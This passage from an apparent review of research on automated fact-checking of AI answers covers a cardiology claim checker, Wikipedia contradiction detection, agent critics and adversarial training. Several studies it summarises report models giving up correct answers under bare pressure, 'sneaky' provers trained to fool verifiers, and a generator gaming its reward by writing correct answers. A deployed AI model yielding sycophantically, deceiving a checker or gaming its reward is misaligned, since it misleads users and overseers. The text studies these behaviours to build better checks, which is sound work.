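
GPT-5.4 also served as a second judge. It assessed all 606 challenged claims, and 300 that the checker had marked as supported, against the passages already retrieved. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the claims. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.505, which is usually described as moderate.

Challenged claims made up two-thirds of that sample, a far larger share than in the pipeline's actual output. Weighting the groups by their real sizes would raise raw agreement to about 95%, almost all of it on claims that both models accept, but kappa would stay at about 0.48.

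GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 genuine errors. It disputed only 11 of the 300 supported claims, and the internist found that three of those 11 were wrong. She also read 89 claims that both models accepted and found two errors. The second model's objections are therefore a good guide to which claims a reviewer should check.

The same counts show roughly what would happen if the two models worked together. The estimates below apply the sample's rates to all 14,274 accepted claims.

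| Who challenges a claim | Challenges | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 606 | 47% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | about 906 | 42% | 51% |
| Either model | about 1,129 | 38% | 58% |
| Both models | 383 | 61% | 32% |

Flagging a claim when either model objects would catch about 143 of the 452 missed errors but add about 380 false alarms. Flagging it only when both object would remove 173 of the 322 false alarms but miss 50 more genuine errors. The effect of either rule is smaller than it would be with two independent checkers. The estimate of 143 extra catches is based on three errors among 11 claims, so the true gain could be much smaller or up to twice as large.

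GPT-5.4 was also judging its own writing. It had produced the claims from memory, so where it had a threshold wrong, it may have been less likely to accept the passage that contradicted it. A judge from another developer might do better, and Masimov's group acknowledge that they can't rule out shared blind spots.

### What repeated runs can show

On average, a single run caught only 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 distinct errors, depending on the search setting. Combining all three runs in a setting raised this to between 71% and 80%. More than half of the errors caught in a setting turned up in just one run, and about 12% turned up in all three.

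Masimov and colleagues attribute the instability to the models' random variation and recommend running the pipeline three times where recall matters. At 1.65 cents per check, three runs would cost about five cents a question.

However, the figures don't show that checking one answer three times would double recall. GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer for each run, so an error found only in the first run may not have appeared in the other two. If it didn't, counting those runs as failures understates the checker's recall. If the error did appear in all three answers, a challenge in one run would help readers of the other answers only if a program matched the claims across answers.

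Verification bias instead inflates measured recall, because the list of 59 errors includes only those the checker challenged at least once, in some run and some setting. The four settings together therefore catch all 59 by definition. The single-run figures are close to the 39% recall implied by the blind check, but the two measure different things and their agreement is partly luck.

Checking one stored answer several times would isolate variation in the checker's verdicts, because the text would stay fixed. Comparing the four settings comes closer to this than comparing runs, since all four were given the same claims. The next table shows what happens to the distinct claims if a user acts only on those challenged in at least a given number of settings, in any run.

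| Settings in which the checker objected | Distinct claims | Precision | Share of the 59 errors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 160 | 37% | 100% |
| At least two | 110 | 42% | 78% |
| At least three | 75 | 51% | 64% |
| All four | 55 | 56% | 53% |

Repeated objections are a useful but weak sign that a claim is wrong. Even when the checker challenged a claim in all four settings, it was wrong in 18 of 55 cases. Changing the passages didn't stop the same model from misreading the same claims.

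### What happened when the pipeline rewrote claims

The pipeline had no adjudicator, so GPT-5.4 received mistaken challenges along with sound ones. The table shows what happened to the genuine errors and to the claims the checker wrongly refuted.

| Outcome of the distinct claim | Genuine errors | Checker mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened into something more defensible | 8 | 17 |
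| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged despite the challenge | 1 | 12 |
| Still disputed after three rounds | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different checks | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

The pipeline repaired 38 errors but made 15 correct claims wrong. GPT-5.4 had instructions to fix the specific problem the checker had described, and when that problem didn't exist, the easiest way to comply was often to change a correct answer. The fault is in the challenge, so better writing wouldn't solve this.

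Weakening a claim does less damage but still leaves the reader with less information. Of the 18 distinct claims that another medical source supported, 11 became vaguer, and the checker stopped objecting once a claim was too vague to contradict anything.

The loop of checking and rewriting ended with no objections left in 85.2% to 95.1% of checks, depending on the setting, but this means only that the checker had stopped objecting. Across all 1,920 final answers, it still objected to 76 claims. On review, 27 of these had been correct before the checker refuted them, and 49 were genuine errors. Of the 49, 26 were original errors that rewriting hadn't fixed, 17 (35%) were introduced by correction, three came from another edition and three were new.

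Masimov and colleagues gave 44 cases of correction harm to GPT-5.4, a more reliable checker, and it would have left 20 of the original claims unchanged. Adding its verdict before any rewriting would therefore have prevented those 20 cases, but it would also have left some genuine errors uncorrected.

### How much safer the answers became

The 49 errors were in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%. Masimov and colleagues read this favourably, saying that the pipeline started with 284 errors, ended with 32 faulty answers, and so reduced false content roughly tenfold. They also point out that 95 of the 100 accepted claims the internist read were correct, that none of the five errors was an invention, and that the whole study cost $51.82 in model fees. The fees don't include the human work of building the question set and auditing the challenges.

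The tenfold figure compares errors at the start with answers at the end. The number of errors itself fell from 284 to 49, or nearly sixfold.

A bigger problem is that the 1.7% covers only errors the checker was still disputing at the end, so it is not the chance that a doctor reading an answer would meet a mistake. It leaves out an estimated 452 errors that the checker had accepted from the start. The pipeline still improved the answers. If rewriting left those 452 errors untouched, the total fell from 736 to 501, or by about a third. At the limits of the interval, the reduction would be 62% or 19%. With an estimated 452 undetected errors in 1,920 answers, up to 24% of final answers could contain one, though the share would be lower if some answers contain several.

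One internist did all the clinical review, so there is no measure of how often another doctor would disagree. The checker was a small model chosen for its low price, and a stronger one would probably do better, judging by GPT-5.4's estimated recall. All the writing and checking models came from OpenAI, and the four guidelines cover one branch of medicine, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

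The pattern of errors may generalize better. About two-thirds of the 59 genuine errors were either wrong numbers or recommendations stated too strongly, too weakly or the wrong way round. Only six were false citations, which cited part of a guideline for something it didn't contain. Most errors differed only slightly from the truth, as did all five that the internist found among the accepted claims.

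### Contradictions in Wikipedia

An audit of human-written text had a precision close to the cardiology checker's. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, an agent that takes a statement from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it.

CLAIRE keeps searching after it finds evidence for a claim, whereas an ordinary fact-checker would mark the claim as supported and stop. For example, one Wikipedia table gave 1492 as the year a French king created the title Duke of Châtellerault. CLAIRE looks further and finds another article, which shows that the title dates from 1515 and that the first duke was born in 1492. It can also look up background on people with similar names and explain technical terms, so that a person can judge whether a contradiction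 is real.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 statements drawn at random from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as real contradictions, a precision of 52% (interval 38% to 66%). The confirmed contradictions make up 3.3% of the sample, which the researchers rightly call a minimum because nobody read the 656 statements that CLAIRE accepted. Its recall is unknown for the same reason. The false-alarm rate was about 3%. The cardiology checker, which used a different model on different text, had a similar precision, share of inconsistent statements and false-alarm rate.

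Many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from missing context. It mixed up people who shared a name, treated rounded numbers as contradictions, and compared statements about different periods. These mistakes seem just as likely with claims extracted from an AI answer, as the David Beckham example suggests.

A contradiction is also weaker evidence than a wrong claim, because it shows that at least one of two statements is false but not which one. And the method can't find errors that Wikipedia repeats consistently.

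CLAIRE was built to help people, and the researchers also tested it with eight experienced editors. Each editor spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, and another 30 minutes on a different article with any search engine or chatbot they liked. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. That is a substantial gain over a realistic alternative, but the sample was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions. In an ordinary article, editors would spend more of their time dismissing false alarms.

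The study also casts doubt on some benchmark labels. In FEVEROUS, one of the datasets Lo and colleagues used to test their opposing teams, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflict with something else in Wikipedia. A checker that found the conflicting passage would score lower for it.

### Checking today's news

Claims about current events can be harder to check than guidelines because the evidence may not exist yet. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested a system called RealTiCheck on 174 claims less than 24 hours old. It searches the web for news reports, uses a language model to judge whether each one supports the claim, and combines the results. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged the same claims using the evidence available at the time.

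A user can set how much of the evidence must support a claim before RealTiCheck approves it. At a threshold of 75%, the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of its approvals and judged the other 12% or so unsupported. The cardiology checker's equivalent of that 12% was 3.2%, but the two systems can't be ranked on these figures because claims that people send to fact-checkers are wrong far more often than sentences in a medical answer.

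At a threshold of 25%, RealTiCheck reached an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims, and 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous. How good these scores are depends on the share of claims that were supported. A system that approved everything would score 0.82 if 70% of the claims were supported, and 0.67 if half were. The unanimous claims were presumably easier.

On older benchmark claims, using only relevant documents raised the system's macro-F1 by 14.7%, using only mainstream news raised it by 5.9%, and doing both raised it by 19.1%. Arya and colleagues also found that approving a claim by majority vote among the documents often worked less well than setting a threshold. Several websites may repeat one report, so counting them as separate votes can make weak evidence look strong.

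Some practitioners are already convinced. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) described leaving an agent overnight to check 82 photographs from the social network X. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, called the results brilliant. One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox edition didn't go on sale until June 2005.

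A tired human checker would miss this kind of detail, and the agent gave a source for it. But Caulfield's account is a practitioner's opinion supported by chosen examples. They show that such an agent can produce an excellent check, but he doesn't report how often its verdicts are wrong or compare it with people or other systems. He also says that the output still needs human validation.

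## What happens to an answer after it is challenged

Finding an error improves an answer only if the model revising the answer then fixes it, and a false alarm does little harm unless the model changes a correct claim. A challenger with respectable precision and recall can therefore still make answers worse, if the model fixes few real errors and changes correct claims in response to mistaken challenges. Most experiments on revision use agent tasks or exam questions, not claims taken from longer answers, but in both cases the result depends on how many errors are fixed and how many correct claims are made wrong.

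### When a challenge does more good than harm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition. Take N answers, and let p be the share that would be wrong without a challenger. The recovery rate r is the share of those wrong answers that the challenger's presence turns into right ones. The disruption rate d is the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones. The system gains prN right answers and loses (1 − p)dN, so the share of right answers changes by

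change = pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive when pr + pd > d, which gives

p > d / (r + d)

If the system repairs 20% of wrong answers (r) and spoils 10% of correct ones (d), it improves accuracy only when more than a third of the answers start out wrong (p > 0.1/0.3). With 40 wrong answers in 100, it repairs eight and spoils six. With 20 wrong, it repairs four and spoils eight. If only 3% of 1,000 claims are wrong, it repairs six and spoils 97. To break even in that last case with the same r, it could spoil only about 0.6% of correct answers.

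A claim challenger can reach a rate that low because only the claims it refutes are rewritten. Its disruption rate (d) is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the share of false alarms that become new errors. Its recovery rate (r) is recall multiplied by the share of detected errors that are repaired. In the cardiology pipeline, the rewriter repaired about 64% of the genuine errors and turned 20% of the wrongly refuted claims into errors. If that rewriter were paired with a challenger with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, r would be about 51% and d would be 1%, so the break-even prevalence would be about 2%. The pair would introduce about ten errors per 1,000 claims at a prevalence of either 3% or 1%, but would repair 15 at 3% and five at 1%.

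The condition gives equal weight to repairing an error and introducing a new one. If one matters more than the other, the two terms need different weights, as in the cost rule for human review.

### An accurate critic that made an agent worse

Vasudev's group tested agents that work through a task in steps, such as searching and then answering. At each step, a small critic model estimated the chance that the attempt would fail. If the estimate was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last step or added a warning. This is quite different from checking claims, because the critic gave no reason and cited no evidence.

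The critic separated failing from successful attempts very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. Yet on 100 questions that each require several facts, undoing steps cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70% in its best setting and lost about four percentage points in its worst.

Vasudev and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents respond to interruption. Across two sets of tasks, GLM recovered 25% of its failures and lost 15% of its successes, while MiniMax recovered 12% and lost 35%. At these rates, interruption should help only if GLM fails on more than 37% of tasks, or MiniMax on more than 75%. Both agents failed less often than that on the 100 questions, and neither gained, as these thresholds predict. The rates are only a rough guide to the size of the effect, since they imply a fall of 18 points for MiniMax and the actual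 fall was 26. The paper also reports that MiniMax lost 7.3 tasks for every one it recovered, but the paper's table lists 62 losses and 61 recoveries.

The critic is also part of the problem, because a high AUROC is compatible with many false alarms. In one test of a third agent, Qwen-3-8B, the critic intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 questions, although the agent alone had answered 58 correctly. It therefore intervened at least three times on at least 36 questions that the agent could answer. Success stayed below the original 57% at every threshold from 40% to 90%. Interrupting at random, equally often, did almost as well as following the critic (49% against 51%).

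All the losses came from attempts in which the agent would have had the right answer within its first two steps. On one question about a year, Qwen correctly answered 1974 straight away, but after three interventions it searched at length and settled on 2004. MiniMax ran out of steps and gave no answer on 46% of questions with the critic, compared with 3% without it. A pipeline that requires only one rewritten sentence can't run out of steps in this way, so the 26-point fall probably overstates the danger for factual claims.

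Even a perfect critic, which interrupted only attempts bound to fail, would have raised the success rate by four to eight points. Always choosing the better of two finished attempts would have raised it by seven to 11 points. A fact-checking pipeline could similarly keep both the original claim and the rewritten one and choose between them at the end.

### Trying it on a small sample first

Because r and d vary so much between agents, Vasudev's group recommend a pilot test. The developer runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, counts the answers that changed in each direction, and estimates p, r and d. The developer then uses the critic only if p exceeds d/(r + d) by a safe margin.

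The test used a simulated household robot run by Qwen-3-8B, which failed 89% of the pilot tasks. With r at 12% and d at 56%, the break-even failure rate was 82%, so the critic was expected to help. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. This matched the prediction, but the gain was close to the smallest the test could detect.

The pilot also had few successes from which to estimate d, about five in each pass over 50 tasks. Fifty factual claims with a 3% error rate would instead contain only one or two errors, far too few to estimate r. But d depends only on acceptable claims and r only on wrong ones, so a developer can measure d on everyday answers and r on a separate collection of natural errors.

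An agent that starts over may also succeed on one attempt and fail on another by chance. Some "recoveries" and "disruptions" would therefore happen without any critic, and running the agent a second time without the critic would show how many.

### Giving way to a rebuttal

Models have long given up correct answers under little pressure. In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models to classify texts or answer questions, then challenged them without evidence, for example by asking "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

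Every model changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but this wasn't enough to improve accuracy. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell six points because 88% of its first answers were right. By the condition above, the challenges could have raised its accuracy only if at least 26% of its first answers had been wrong, even assuming that every changed wrong answer became right.

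Fine-tuning a small model on invented conversations, half of which required a change of answer, cut the accuracy it lost when challenged from 9.5 points to 3.8. It still lost 13 points on harder tasks and challenges left out of its training. Laban and colleagues also warned against the opposite fault, since a "stubborn" model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on their measure.

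More recent models also yield when challenged, and how much they yield depends on who seems to be speaking. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, took multiple-choice questions on which models disagreed and showed each of eight models an opposing answer with its full reasoning. The opposing answer appeared either as a user's follow-up message or alongside the model's own answer, in which case the model had to pick the more accurate of the two.

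Seven of the eight models accepted the opposing answer more often when it came in a follow-up message than when they compared the two answers side by side. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80% of its correct answers after a follow-up message and 43% in the side-by-side comparison. GPT-4.1 gave up 24% and 13%, respectively. GPT-4o mini was the exception, with 27% and 36%.

The table shows averages across all eight models. The last column is calculated from those averages, assuming a challenger with a precision of one third, roughly the precision in the earlier example at 3% prevalence.

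| How the challenge arrives | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Net change in right answers per 100 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 56% | 31% | −2 |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 66% | 45% | −8 |
| Follow-up with the answer only | 32% | 16% | 0 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 65% | 43% | −7 |
| "The answer should be C" | 93% | 76% | −20 |

A bare assertion reduced the number of right answers the most, because the models accepted it almost regardless of whether it was right. The formal follow-up with no reasoning gained about as many right answers as it lost, mainly because the models seldom changed their answers in response. GPT-4.1 would gain about four right answers per 100 challenges in the side-by-side comparison and less than one in conversation.

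Kim and Khashabi advise anyone trying to correct a model to open a new session and ask the model to compare the two answers. A pipeline can easily do this by giving a fresh model the original claim, the proposed correction and the evidence, instead of telling the writer model that it made a mistake. However, the experiment used exam questions without documents, and a quotation from a guideline should make it easier to tell a sound challenge from an unsound one.

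### Asking an agent to reconsider a group's answer

A challenge can also come from an agent that helped produce the answer. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) had Llama 3 agents discuss questions and settle on an answer. Each agent then separately said whether it agreed, and had to propose a new answer if it didn't.

When agents saw only the group's answer, they challenged about 20% of answers on MMLU and MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), and about 70% on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts). The rate fell to around 10% on all four benchmarks when agents read the group's discussion first.

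Kaesberg also tested whether the agents could recognise bad answers by replacing the group's answers with deliberately wrong ones written by a different model. The agents challenged 99% of the wrong answers on SQuAD 2.0, about 90% on StrategyQA and only about 60% on the two sets of exam questions. They challenged the group's own answers less often.

Their revisions still didn't help. Scores fell by about 3% to 6% on StrategyQA and SQuAD 2.0 and barely moved on the exam questions. More answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Kaesberg's explanation is that a lone agent lacks the reasoning the group had built up. Letting the challenger write the replacement also means that a false alarm can directly make the final answer wrong, especially on a yes-or-no question, where the only alternative to a correct answer is the wrong one.

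Agents raised fewer challenges after reading the discussion. They may have learned why a correct answer was correct, or they may have been persuaded to drop sound objections. To distinguish these explanations, a study would need to include wrong answers backed by equally persuasive discussions.

### Training a model to weigh a challenge

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to judge a challenge before revising. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, and questions whose answers a program can check. Each exchange in training has four steps:

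1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, even if it looks correct. It doesn't see the reference answer.
3. The model reads the objection, rules on whether the objection's answer is right, and only then gives a final answer.
4. A program checks the first answer, the ruling and the final answer against the reference and calculates a reward.

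The reward falls equally for abandoning a correct answer and for rejecting a correct challenge, so the model can't do well by accepting every challenge or rejecting every one. The objections themselves earn no reward, so the model has no reason to write weak ones.

Abbasloo and Cheng then tested the models on 327 questions with objections from 17 challengers, some of them much stronger than the models being tested. The table covers the cases in which exactly one side was right.

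| Model | Ended right after a wrong challenge | Ended right after a right challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 53% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 89% | 53% |
| Gemma-2 9B, before training | 25% | 93% |
| Gemma-2 9B, after training | 90% | 55% |

The training made the models far better at keeping right answers, but it also made them reject many correct challenges. Whether it improves accuracy overall depends on the challenger's precision, which is the share of its challenges that are correct. If a third are correct, the untrained Qwen would end up right about 64% of the time and the trained one 77%. Ignoring every challenge would give 67%, so the untrained model would do better by not listening at all. If 85% are correct, the untrained model would reach 79% and the trained one only 59%. The two versions perform equally well when about 54% of challenges are correct.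 A writer trained in this way therefore suits a setting where errors are rare and most challenges are false alarms.

The models accepted fewer challenges, but they also got better at distinguishing right challenges from wrong ones. This improvement can be measured by dividing the odds of accepting a right challenge by the odds of accepting a wrong one. A model that accepted both at the same rate would score 1. The ratio rose from 6.0 to 9.1 for Qwen and from 4.6 to 10.6 for Gemma.

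Control conditions show which part of the training mattered. The results are for Qwen3-8B responding to its own objections, and both columns are shares of all questions.

| Training | Right first answer abandoned | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 62.8% |
| Reward for a single answer, no objection | 13.9% | 61.7% |
| Reward for a second attempt, no objection | 15.0% | 60.7% |
| SCoRe, an earlier self-correction method | 12.2% | 64.9% |
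| Objection included, reward for the first answer only | 14.0% | 61.8% |
| Full method without a reward for the ruling | 2.9% | 70.5% |
| Full method | 1.0% | 73.5% |

Nearly all of the model's improvement in withstanding objections came from rewarding the answer it gave after an objection, and rewarding the ruling added a little more. Practice at answering didn't help, and neither did reading objections without a reward for what came next.

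Objections helped more when they addressed the specific answer. Across nine public benchmarks, the full method, which trains a model with its own objections to its answers, raised final accuracy by 5.9 points, while training with generic objections raised it by 2.7. Using objections from a larger model raised it by 5.1 points, so they worked no better than the model's own.

To check that the improvement didn't come simply from the trained model raising weaker objections, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version of Qwen the same first answers and the same objections, written by Gemini-3.8-flash. The full method still raised accuracy from 52% to 66%, and none of the controls improved on the untrained model.

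The method needs a reference answer for every training question, which is easy to get for exam questions and code but not for sentences from a long medical answer. The models also had no source documents to consult. A writer given a guideline passage could check the challenge against it instead of relying on memory, and the trade-off between holding to an answer and yielding to a challenge might be less severe.

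### Challenges that nobody answers

All these experiments present a model with a challenge and require it to respond. On Moltbook, a live forum for AI agents, challenges almost never got a response. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, compared three weeks of Moltbook posts with older discussions in five Reddit communities on similar topics. They identified challenges by searching replies for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong".

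On Moltbook, 1.8% of challenges drew any reply, compared with 58.8% on Reddit. The challenged author came back in 1.2% of cases, against 40.9%.

A language model judged that only 22% of the replies the phrase search picked out on Moltbook were real challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the false matches by dividing each forum's follow-up rate by the share of its matches that were real challenges. This gives about 8% for Moltbook and 89% for Reddit, and narrows the gap between them from 33-fold to 11-fold. The correction assumes that every follow-up belonged to a real challenge, so both figures are upper limits. Even at the upper limit, more than nine in ten real challenges on Moltbook went unanswered.

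The two forums differ in more than who writes on them, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They gave four models the same challenges and varied whether the model could see the text of the challenge, whether it received a notification, and whether it could take more than one turn. Seeing the text made the most consistent difference. GPT-5.4 used phrases associated with repair, such as "to clarify" or "you're right", in 41% of cases when it saw the challenge and in 8% when it didn't. A comment of the same length on a related topic that contained no challenge had no effect, and a notification alone did not reliably help.

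A developer should therefore confirm that the full challenge, with its evidence, reaches whichever model revises the answer. But Zhang's group didn't establish whether the challenges were correct. They would count a reply of "you're right" to a false alarm as a repair, so their results can't distinguish revisions that fixed an error from those that damaged a correct answer.

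## Training a challenger to find real errors

Most challengers in the earlier tests were general-purpose models following an instruction. Developers can also train a model for the job, usually with reinforcement learning. The model produces several verdicts on the same claim, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring verdicts more likely. The scoring rule matters a lot when errors are rare, because two obvious rules reward useless challengers.

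### What the reward pays for

Suppose 1,000 claims contain 30 genuine errors. The table compares three strategies under three rewards.

| Strategy | Hits | False alarms | One point per hit | Accuracy | One point per hit, minus a quarter per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge everything | 30 | 970 | 30 | 3% | −212.5 |
| Challenge nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Recall of 80%, false-alarm rate of 5% | 24 | 48.5 | 24 | 94.6% | 11.9 |

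A challenger that isn't penalized for false alarms does best by disputing every claim. Rewarding it with a point for each claim it handles correctly creates the opposite problem, because each false alarm then loses it a point. A useful challenger that finds 24 of the 30 errors, but raises two false alarms for each one, would score lower than a challenger that disputes nothing.

A smaller penalty for false alarms ranks the useful challenger first, and in this example any penalty below about half a point is small enough. If a hit earns one point and a false alarm loses c points, disputing a claim raises the challenger's expected score when the probability that the claim is wrong exceeds c/(1 + c). This rule is equivalent to the cost rule for human review, so a developer can set c from the same costs. If a needless check costs £2 and a missed error costs £100, c is 0.02.

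A developer can also let the challenger answer "uncertain". *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) uses a positive reward for correct responses, zero for uncertain ones and a negative reward for incorrect ones, but it applies this to a model that writes answers, not one that checks them. For a challenger, the size of the penalty relative to the reward would matter. If a right verdict earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the more likely verdict has an expected score of at least zero, so "uncertain" is never the better choice. If a wrong verdict loses three points, "uncertain" has the highest expected score when the probability of an error is between 25% and 75%.

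### Training on half errors, working with 3%

A model trained on everyday claims gets few examples of errors. If 3% of claims are wrong, more than a third of training batches of 32 claims will contain no errors. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a detector that scores each word fragment in an answer. Wrong fragments were so rare in the training data that the detector tended to give low scores, and the remedy was to give those fragments more weight. Many developers instead use balanced sampling, in which half the training examples contain an error.

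Balancing the training data also changes what an accuracy reward encourages. Accepting every claim now scores only 50%, and each error counts for as much as 32 acceptable claims would in everyday text. If a challenger trained this way learns perfectly, then in everyday use it will dispute any claim with more than a 3% chance of being wrong. That may suit a task in which missed errors do serious harm, but the developer has set this threshold unintentionally.

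Recalibration corrects the probabilities that such a model states. Let t be the share of errors in training and π the share in use. Then

odds in use = stated odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [t/(1 − t)]

With t at 50% and π at 3%, this multiplies the stated odds by 3/97.

| Probability of an error stated after balanced training | Probability when 3% of claims are errors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
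| 90% | 22% |
| 97% | 50% |
| 99% | 75% |

The developer should raise the cut-off on the stated probability from 50% to about 89% so that the challenger disputes only claims with at least a 20% chance of being wrong, which is the threshold for a penalty of a quarter point. Similarly, if errors count w times as much as acceptable claims in training, the stated odds of error come out about w times too high, and dividing them by w corrects them.

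Recalibration doesn't make the model better at ranking claims. With a higher cut-off, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. The formula also assumes that errors look the same in training and in use, and that acceptable claims do too. This is doubtful when the training errors are planted, so a developer needs some labelled natural claims to check whether about one in five of those given a 20% probability of error are wrong.

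Some trained checkers return only a verdict, with no probability to adjust. A developer could run such a checker ten times on each claim and use the share of "error" verdicts as a score. Labelled claims would then show how often claims with each score are actually wrong.

### An opponent that learns to fool the checker

A fixed collection of planted errors stops being useful once the model can catch them all. Anil and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2021 with the prover-verifier game, in which one model tries to convince another and both improve. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, turned it into a training method for language models and tested it on school mathematics, where a program can check every final answer. Each round has three steps:

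1. The researchers train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each.
2. They train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do.
3. They add the new solutions to the training data and train a fresh verifier on the mixture.

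To test the verifiers, Kirchner's group trained separate sneaky provers against them. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack, at least within the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable for several more rounds. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

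Sneaky provers are one illustration of a general weakness, which is that hostile wording or evidence can mislead a checker.

Two failures in the experiment matter for anyone adapting the method. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. Training also went less well under a different reward, which gave a prover a flat penalty for any solution that didn't fit its role. The researchers think the two roles developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Belikova and Rykov had the same worry about traces in synthetic benchmarks.

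### Self-play on answers drawn from documents

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, bring a similar contest to factual claims. Their detector reads an answer beside its source documents and lists any passages that contradict the documents or go beyond them. Its opponent, the generator, starts from the same base model and learns to write errors the detector tends to miss. The training runs as follows:

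1. The researchers first train the detector on RAGTruth, the collection of model-written answers in which people marked the errors.
2. They give the generator a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions with known answers and supporting passages, and ask for a plausible but incorrect answer.
3. The detector judges each invented answer ten times. The generator earns 1 minus the share of tries in which the detector caught the error, so an error caught three times in ten earns 0.7. An error that is never caught earns nothing, since the detector has no successful attempt to learn from and the "error" may not be one.
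4. The researchers freeze the generator and use it to write new errors, keeping those that earn a positive reward. They add an equal number of faithful answers.
5. They train the detector on this mixture, with one point for each correct verdict on whether an answer contains an error.
6. The improved detector then becomes the generator's new target, and the cycle starts again.

The generator aims for errors the detector catches only sometimes, since the detector can learn only from those. The training algorithm compares several of the detector's outputs for the same item and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the detector always or never catches an error, all its outputs score the same, so none is reinforced.

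### Keeping the invented errors wrong

The generator can exploit the reward by writing a correct answer. The detector rightly accepts it, but the program records a missed error and rewards the generator. Worse, the answer then enters the training data mislabeled as an error, which trains the detector to flag true claims.

Yang's group therefore reward an invented answer only if it omits the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the documents. To check for the correct answer, a program matches text and a model looks for aliases. One HotpotQA question is when a certain English chemist died. Answering 1905, the wrong year, passes. Describing the chemist without giving a year would also pass, because the correct year is missing, so the generator loses a point if a further check finds its answer evasive.

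To see whether these safeguards work, the researchers ran the generator on 500 questions and read ten randomly chosen outputs from each version.

| Version | Outputs that contained an error, of 10 | Outputs kept for training, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 9 | 91 |
| No penalty for evasive answers | 7 | 277 |
| No tests for a real error | 0 | 500 |

Without the tests, the generator stopped writing errors, so some safeguard is necessary. But this version earned an average reward of 1.0, which the published formula can't produce, because an error caught once in ten tries earns 0.9 and one never caught earns zero. The researchers had presumably changed another rule too.

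Nine out of ten is also weak evidence that the labels are good, since the 95% interval runs from 60% to 98%. If one label in ten is wrong, the detector is learning to raise some false alarms. The researchers report no similar count for the faithful answers.

The two tests also limit which errors the generator can learn to write. An answer that keeps the correct fact and names nothing new, but overstates a finding or drops a qualifier, fails both tests and earns no reward. Exaggerations were especially hard for models to identify in the peer-review tests, so self-play may give a detector too little practice at finding them.

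### What self-play gained

On RAGTruth, one round of self-play raised the average F1 of a small Qwen model from 78.9 to 80.5. Recall rose from 77.4% to 80.1% and precision was almost unchanged, at 81.0%. A Llama model gained 1.1 points.

The gains were larger for a version of the Qwen detector that writes out its reasoning. Its F1 was 70.1 after training on the human labels, and three rounds of self-play raised it to 72.9, 73.8 and 74.3. Yang and colleagues point out that this nearly matches GPT-4o, at 74.5, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. The version that gives its verdict directly already scored 78.9 before any self-play. Adding reasoning therefore lowered F1 by more than self-play raised it, at least in a model of this size.

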